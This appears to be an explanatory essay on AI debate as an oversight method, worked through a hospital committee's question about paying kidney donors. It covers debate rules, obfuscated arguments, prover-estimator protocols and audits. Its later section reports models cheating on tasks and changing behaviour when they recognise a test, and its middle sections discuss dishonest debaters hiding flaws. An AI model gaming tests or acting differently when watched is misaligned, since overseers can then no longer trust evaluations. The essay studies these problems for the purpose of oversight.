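Neutral rewriting seems to be untested in debates on moral questions, where it is also riskier than in debates on factual ones. A rewriter might delete an accurate description of dialysis along with the jargon, even though that description can be a reason. Replacing "selling a kidney out of desperation" with "responding to a financial incentive" takes a side. Each advocate should therefore approve the plain version of its own case. The judge could read the plain versions, record a provisional verdict, and then read the originals.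 If she changes her mind, she should say what she learned from the originals.

A scoring sheet that the judge completes before voting is meant to reduce inattention. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic problems. Eleven came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing advocate had often pointed out the flaw correctly. A sheet on which the judge records each objection and whether anyone answered it would make such a flaw harder to overlook.

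Liu and colleagues coded how judges in the detective-story debates explained their verdicts, recording the main evidence cited, any mention of biased argument, how the judge understood the task and any expression of doubt. Only the main evidence was associated with accuracy. This is a correlation from small groups, but it suggests using the sheet to ask judges what supports a claim instead of asking them to look for tricks.

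*From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), in which AI models reasoned together using fixed types of contribution, gives slight support for more structure. All three AI judges rated the results above those of unstructured debate but below a single model's answers, though they compared only four outputs from each method.

A score sheet that adds up points can decide a moral question before the debate begins. A sheet with five boxes for consequences and one for rights would favor whichever side has the better consequences. The judge should instead list the reasons and explain how they led to her verdict, without using a formula.

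### Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem their rules did not solve, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know must contain a mistake, but neither side can find it.

The debate about counting primes worked because the opponent knew the true count for every range. Suppose instead that the question is whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. The liar says it is prime, divides the possible values of its smallest factor into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains that factor. The opponent knows that one claim is false but can only guess which. After ten divisions, the chance that every guess was right is 1 in 1,024.

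This example looks suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano could construct less obvious ones for all the physics problems they studied. A debater picks a supporting claim that would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. Honest arguments can look the same because they may also be long and depend on every step. An expert may know from experience that an argument is bad but be unable to show a layperson why.

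Moral arguments can easily take this form. Suppose an advocate offers a 40-step argument that paying donors wrongs nobody. The committee member finds each step 98 percent likely to be right but still rejects the conclusion. If her doubts about the steps are independent, the chance that all 40 hold is only 45 percent, so her position is reasonable even though she can't name the faulty step. But someone who rejected the conclusion out of prejudice could give the same defense, and no quick test like the one for prime numbers can show whether her doubt comes from insight or prejudice.

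*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. That may be true, but the explanation helps only if one of the advocates can find it in time.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which one AI, the prover, defends an answer and its opponent, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in the prover's argument.

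1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The prover gains if these show that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it said, and loses if they show the opposite.
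5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the two AIs repeat the process from the second step.
6. At the last level, a person's judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the prover says that paying donors wrongs nobody, and the estimator gives this a 10 percent probability. The prover objects that this is too low and offers three claims that together would establish it: donors would understand the risks, they would have a decent alternative, and the price would be fair. The estimator gives these probabilities of 90, 60 and 80 percent. If the claims are independent, the probability that all three hold is 43 percent, which contradicts the estimator's original 10 percent, so the prover gains.

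Suppose the prover hides one false claim among ten, and neither AI can tell which one. The estimator gives each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to about a hundredth. The prover earns almost nothing, so it no longer benefits from hiding a flaw. Rewards also grow from one level to the next, so an honest prover can recover its losses when a dishonest estimator's estimates are finally checked against the truth.

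The proof assumes that an honest prover knows the answers to its own smaller claims and has a stable argument, meaning that small errors in those claims don't change its conclusion. It also assumes that the estimator has somewhat more computing power than the prover and can adapt to the prover's strategy, and that the person at the end judges correctly. The protection against dishonest provers holds on average, not for every question. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrects.

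When the only honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, which makes sense for computer code proposed by an AI. On the kidney question, however, rejecting the argument for payment keeps the present law, so a mistaken rejection can also lead to deaths.

The newer protocol by Li and colleagues, in which the opponent may object that an argument is too sensitive, offers stronger guarantees, making honesty the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Suppose each claim rests on 99 smaller ones, with the same stability as when two-thirds of studies agree, and the debate goes three levels deep. A full check would cover about 970,000 claims. But one random line of questioning has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim, so about 190 of them would expose a lie 95 percent of the time. Li and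 colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's answers and assumes nothing about how they reach them.

### When the judge's own answers are wrong

One such assumption is that people make a limited number of mistakes in unknown places. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposed a protocol for that case. One AI argues that a statement is true, and a critic argues that it isn't. The critic may choose a small fraction of all the questions a judge might face and change the judge's answers to them however it likes. If both AIs have unlimited computing power, the first can win only with an argument that would hold up despite any errors in that fraction of the answers.

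Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic once the question is known, so that the critic can't choose its targets as the debate unfolds. The copy decides which answers to overwrite, and a random sample of questions shows whether it is overwriting too many.

Irving points out that the fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions count. People might be wrong on 2 percent of the questions they normally face, but skilled debaters could steer them toward strange questions on which they are wrong far more often. Moral philosophers routinely do this with cases such as the runaway trolley.

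In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what fraction of answers the critic may overwrite. An experimenter can't measure how often people are wrong about questions that have no known answers. Dai also worried that the critic could overwrite every answer relevant to a particular dispute, because those might be a tiny fraction of the total. Suppose a judge might face 1,000 moral questions, 15 of them about organs. A critic that may overwrite 2 percent can change 20 answers, so it could change all 15 about organs and defeat any argument about kidneys.

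Irving's reply offered two ways to set the fraction. Sometimes a team of experts with more time can give better answers, and comparing these with the judge's ordinary answers helps estimate the error rate. Otherwise, developers can raise the fraction until the system stops making progress on a task and then lower it a little, though Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing".

Both options work worst on moral questions. A team of bioethicists given a year would probably still disagree about paying donors, and if they agreed, they might share an error. Developers who tune the fraction for scientific research can see whether the system still produces useful results, but on a moral question, "progress" might only mean reaching a verdict. So a committee that wanted verdicts would have a reason to assume that its members are rarely wrong.

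A committee can avoid guessing an error rate by reporting how many of the judge's answers the critic must change to reverse the verdict. A verdict that one change would reverse deserves less confidence than one that takes six changes to reverse. The count doesn't protect against a prejudice behind all six answers.

### The kidney question from start to finish

These rules work best in combination, but some have much stronger evidence behind them than others. In the table, "tested" refers to experiments on related tasks, because nobody has tested any of these rules in a moral debate between AI advocates judged by people.

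| Rule | Failure it targets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | Advantage from speaking last | Used with people, effect not measured |
| Length and speed limits | Winning by volume | Tested with people and with models |
| Quoted evidence | Invented facts | Tested with people |
| Separate fact-checking | One-sided evidence | Only proposed |
| Unanswered points count as conceded | Changing the subject | Used with models, effect not measured |
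| Questioning a saved copy | Shifting meanings | Substitute tried with people |
| Freedom to concede | Defending weak points | Tested with models |
| Freedom to reject both sides | A badly chosen pair of answers | Only proposed |
| Neutral rewriting | Jargon and polish | Only proposed |
| Scoring sheet before the verdict | Overlooked objections | Only proposed |
| Prover-estimator debate | Flaws nobody can find | Only proposed, with a proof |
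| Overwriting some of the judge's answers | The judge's systematic errors | Only proposed |

To use the practical ones, the committee member might first have the question-definer specify the policy, under which the NHS would pay £35,000 to any adult donor outside the poorest fifth of earners. She would also record that she is undecided.

**The record-keeper separates facts from values.** She lists each side's factual claims and checks them. In the debate about paying donors, both advocates accept the waiting-list figures but disagree about whether payment would increase donations. After they briefly debate that question on its own, she estimates a 70 percent chance that it would. She sets aside the question of whether payment is exploitation because it concerns values.

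**The advocates must name the question that decides the verdict.** Each advocate says what would make its own side lose. They agree that the deciding question is whether buying someone's kidney wrongs her if she can get by without the money but has no other way to pay her debts. The committee member checks that her vote depends on the answer. If it doesn't, the advocates have picked the wrong question.

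Both advocates submit their opening arguments at the same time, with at most three claims each, then take turns replying. In a debate about paying kidney donors, the advocate for payment says that donors above the income floor have "a real choice". Its opponent asks a saved copy of that advocate whether this includes a woman with a job and £20,000 of debt. The copy says yes, so the advocate can no longer claim to have meant only financially comfortable donors. The opponent concedes that a high-interest loan might leave the woman worse off than selling a kidney would.

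The advocates give a committee member parallel cases to help her decide whether people may be paid for their kidneys. Each advocate submits three cases, the record-keeper shuffles them, and she judges each one before learning who sent it. She accepts paying soldiers, drug-trial volunteers and the crew of a dangerous fishing boat. She rejects a mine that ruins its workers' lungs, a loan with a kidney as security, and a contract to work off a debt without wages. It seems acceptable to her to pay people to take a risk, but not to accept certain harm, which would rule out paying for kidneys.

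The advocate for payment may now overwrite one of her answers, and it chooses her answer about the mine. The two cases she still rejects both involve pressure from a creditor, which explains her answers as well as the certainty of harm does. If creditor pressure is her real objection, she could accept a pension benefit, one of Armitage's suggested alternatives to cash, provided that creditors couldn't claim it. Her verdict therefore depends on her answer about the mine. On reflection, she decides that she objected to the mine because the owner could have protected the workers' lungs, whereas nobody can donate a kidney without losing it.

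She completes the scoring sheet before voting. It lists the 70 percent estimate, the objections that went unanswered and her reason for setting aside the comparison with the mine. She rejects both the cash payment and the present rules, and supports the pension benefit with 60 percent confidence. A colleague who thinks the comparison is fair can see exactly where they disagree.

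## Testing a debate procedure before relying on it

The committee member ended up supporting the pension benefit with 60 percent confidence, and nobody can look up whether she was right. But her hospital can test the procedure she used. It can run the same debate before many other judges, change one thing at a time, and see whether their verdicts change when, and only when, they should.

| Check | What changes | What stays the same | What counts as failure | Origin |
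|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Who speaks first | Question, sides, advocates | The verdict follows the order | Published, with people |
| Side swap | Which model argues which side | Question, rules | The verdict follows the model | Published, with AI judges |
| Planted flaw | One argument gets worse | Length, tone, other arguments | Support for that side doesn't fall | New, adapted from research on error detection |
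| Style change | Wording of one side | Facts and reasons | Support moves toward the restyled side | Published, with people |
| Delay | Several weeks pass | Question and its description | Verdicts change more than they would without a debate | Published for moral questions, new for debates |
| New opponent | A fresh advocate for the losing side | Question, policy details | Judges switch without naming a new reason | New |
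| Control questions | Disputes with known answers join the moral ones | Rules, advocates, judges | Judges do no better than they would alone | Published for factual debates, new as a mixture |

Nobody seems to have tried the checks marked as new on a moral debate between AI advocates, so they are suggestions.

### Swapping speakers and sides

With simultaneous turns, an experimenter can show half the judges the two speeches in one order and half in the other. If the advocates take turns, the second speech answers the first, so reversing them would make no sense. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* could not swap the order of its turn-by-turn debates for this reason. To test such debates, the hospital would have to hold new ones with the other side opening. It would need several in each order, because an AI rarely writes the same speech twice and a lucky phrase in a single debate could be mistaken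 for an order effect.

The auditor should also test judges who say their minds are made up, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects just as large among people who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* offers a thorough design for the side swap. Six pairs of models each debated every question twice, switching sides for the second debate, and the AI judge read each debate in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question.

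### Changing a reason, or only the wording

A judge who never changes her mind passes both swaps, so the hospital also has to check that she responds when an argument gets worse. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to do this for scientific work. The researchers took experiments from published machine learning papers, inserted one realistic flaw into each, and tested whether AI models noticed. They also showed human reviewers the original and flawed versions side by side and asked which was sounder. Then they revealed the flaw and asked whether it was fair and consequential.

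In the kidney debate, suppose the advocate for payment originally argues that the income floor protects the poorest. The flawed version leaves out the income floor and instead cites the study by Gill and colleagues, as if the incomes of unpaid donors showed who would sell a kidney. Reviewers who support payment and reviewers who oppose it should agree that the change weakens the argument, so that what counts as a flaw doesn't depend on the experimenter's moral view.

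This check is worth running twice, once with the opponent's original speeches, to measure whether judges catch the flaw unaided, and once with the opponent allowed to reply to the flawed version, to measure whether the debate exposes it. Judges should also say what weakened the case, because they may have reacted to an awkward sentence rather than to the flaw. Researchers can use *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of reasoning with marked errors, to test in a similar way whether an oversight method finds real errors or relies on shortcuts.

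AI judges are poor substitutes for people in these tests. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. People's average rating fell from 2.56 for someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves to −0.32 for someone who does so before buying food for their children. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.81. Newer models may do better, but the hospital would have to show that before relying on them.

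The style check changes the wording but keeps the reasons the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the AI that edited their stories a useful rule: change exactly one morally irrelevant detail, alter no more than 10 percent of the text, and leave relationships, intentions and outcomes alone. Edits that small may miss the largest effects, though. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested surface changes to a scenario about insider trading. Changing incidental names, such as the manager's, shifted AI verdicts by 0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, while rewording the sentences shifted them by more than 0.53. An auditor should therefore test rewording separately and have supporters of both sides confirm that it hasn't removed any reasons.

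Some judges should see a polished version of the case for payment, and others a polished version of the case against. If polish helps the case for payment by 12 points and the case against by only 3, the effects of equally skilled advocates won't cancel out. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tests AI models in both directions, pointing the same cue, such as an emotional appeal, first toward one option and then toward the other. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues also tested both directions.

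### Asking again

People change their answers to moral questions even when nobody has argued with them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and number of children. Six of the pairs came up twice in each of three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had used the same method with fewer people.

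If 15 percent of the hospital's judges change their verdict three weeks after the debate, that may be ordinary variation in people's answers. To check, the hospital needs a second group that answers the kidney question twice without hearing a debate. If the debate group changes its verdicts much more often than the second group, and mostly back toward its original opinions, the debate's effect was wearing off. A lasting verdict is only weak reassurance, because Lyu's two chatbots taught people opposite moral outlooks and both outlooks lasted for weeks.

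Some judges may remember their earlier answer. Asking them a related question avoids this problem, for example whether a pension benefit would be acceptable for donating part of a liver. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did something similar with factual questions, testing some judges on a different question from the one debated. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but this gain could easily be due to chance.

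At the same follow-up, a new advocate built on a different model could argue for the side the judge rejected. If she switches and can name a reason she hadn't heard before, the first debate left something out. If she switches but can't name one, she may just be agreeing with whoever spoke last.

Researchers who study citizens' assemblies use the Deliberative Reason Index to assess a whole panel. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) explains that participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a few policies, before and after deliberating. The index is high when any two participants agree about the policies roughly as much as they agree about the statements. A panel can therefore score well while remaining divided. It can also score well because a persuasive advocate taught everyone a one-sided set of considerations and the policy that follows from them.

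### Mixing in questions with known answers

Control questions show whether the judges can follow a debate at all. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says a good one needs a plausible false answer, advocates who know more than the judge, and some facts the judge can check. Neither side should be able to prove its whole case within the length limit, since that would leave the opponent with nothing to do. Questions about Israel's transplant record would probably qualify.

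The hospital should mix these factual questions with the moral ones and not tell the advocates which it will score. Judges who can't spot a misreported study are unlikely to handle an argument about exploitation, so their failure is a strong warning. A good result is less informative because nobody knows whether skill at judging facts carries over to moral questions.

### An audit with invented numbers

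Suppose 200 judges hear a debate about paying donors. Side A argues for payment. Of the 100 judges who hear A first, 62 percent choose it, compared with 44 percent of the 100 who hear it second. All the numbers in this example are invented. The order effect is 18 points, and its 95 percent interval is

$$0.18\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{100}+\frac{0.44\times0.56}{100}}\approx0.18\pm0.14,$$

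or about 4 to 32 points. Order probably matters, but the audit can't tell a nuisance from a disaster.

Averaged over both orders, 53 percent choose A. Two more groups of 200, also balanced for order, then hear altered versions of A's case.

| Change | Support for A | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speaks first instead of second | 62%, compared with 44% | 18 points | 4 to 32 |
| A's wording is smoother | 65%, compared with 53% | 12 points | 2 to 22 |
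| A's argument has a planted flaw | 47%, compared with 53% | 6 points | −4 to 16 |

The estimated effect of speaking first is three times that of having a sound argument. The evidence for this difference is thin, because the 12-point gap has an interval of about −5 to 29, which includes zero.

If a larger audit confirmed that style moved judges more than a serious flaw did, an advocate would gain more by polishing its speech than by repairing its argument, and the side with the worse reasons could win by writing better. The comparison is fair only if the flaw is serious and the stylistic changes are ordinary. A judge may be right to keep her vote for payment when one reason fails if she has five others, so the auditor should also check whether her confidence changed.

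Small audits can also pass a bad procedure. If half of the judges in each order had chosen A, the interval would still run from −14 to 14 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 770 judges per order. The hospital should decide beforehand how large an effect it will tolerate, and pass the procedure only if the whole interval is within that limit in either direction.

### What an audit can miss

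Future advocates may use tricks that today's don't. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an experiment with unpracticed debaters could lead researchers to conclude that honesty wins, even though better debaters would have learned to lie successfully. Kenton and colleagues add that the gap between people and superhuman AI may cause different failures from the gap between two similar models. The hospital should therefore repeat the audit whenever the model changes, and let some advocates try to win by any means the rules allow.

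Advocates may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal signals in all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones, though imperfectly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent after one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57 to 53 percent. These cheating rates are tentative and come from a single task.

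In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure is based on an AI judge's scores, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the behavior changed.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for made a significant difference, and the effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong, but telling it only that it was being tested made no significant difference. That may be consistent with peralice's result, since the added line also described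 what the benchmark measured. The hospital should therefore make its audit debates look like real ones, leave their purpose out of the instructions, and continue checking a random sample of real debates afterward.

Even a perfect score on these tests doesn't show that a panel's verdicts are morally right. For example, a panel might give no weight to the interests of people in debt. Its verdicts could still stay the same after every swap, respond to flaws in arguments about waiting lists, and remain stable for years. An auditor could expose the gap by planting a flaw in an argument about debtors, but would have to think of debtors first.

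*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes three questions about a test: whether it measures the intended property, whether it resembles real use, and what conclusions it supports. If a hospital's debate procedure passes, the hospital can conclude that the verdict probably didn't depend on the order or polish of the arguments, but not that the verdict is right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious about relying on debate. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out how a developer might argue that an AI trained by debate is safe, but it excludes questions that involve value judgments.

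### Reporting a verdict, or declining to give one

The people who run a deliberation usually have a stake in its looking good. The OECD's *Conducting an evaluation*, part of its guidelines for citizens' assemblies and similar bodies, recommends independent evaluation. It reports that 7 percent of the processes it examined had one, while 67 percent relied on members' own reports. For the kidney debate, the auditor should work for neither the hospital nor the company that supplies the advocates. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* ask evaluators to examine how organizers designed the process, how members experienced it, and what it led to. Examining the design would include checking who chose the question and the positions.

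Along with the panel's overall vote, 53 to 47 in favor of payment, the auditor should give the hospital's board the vote in each order, the size of every shift with its interval, and the main reasons judges gave. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, also calls for a list of which failures were in scope and which people or settings the test left out. If no judge had ever been in serious debt, the auditor should state that next to the result.

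Sometimes the honest report is that there is no verdict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues set a precedent in training by counting a preference as a tie whenever it depended on the order of the arguments, but this can leave many pairs undecided. On arguments that people had rated, their small AI judge left 33.5 percent of pairs undecided, and a larger one 10.7 percent. Both judges' preferences changed with the order most often when people had barely preferred one argument, so a reversal may mean that the question is close and not that the judge is unreliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another precedent, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

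The hospital could commit in advance to declaring no verdict in any of these cases:

- The majority changes when the speakers or the models trade places.
- A flaw that both camps consider serious moves judges less than a change of style.
- Judges do no better on the control questions than they would alone.
- The advocates show signs of having recognized the audit and changed their behavior.

The invented audit meets the first condition, because payment wins when its advocate speaks first and loses when the other advocate does. The overall figure of 53 percent doesn't change that conclusion, since its interval runs from about 46 to 60 percent.

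*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that when people disagree or a system is uncertain, it is usually safe to do nothing yet and deliberate further. But waiting can harm kidney patients, so the board should record "no verdict" separately from a vote for the present rules. The board can still adopt the pension benefit on its own judgment, as long as it doesn't claim the debate supported that decision.
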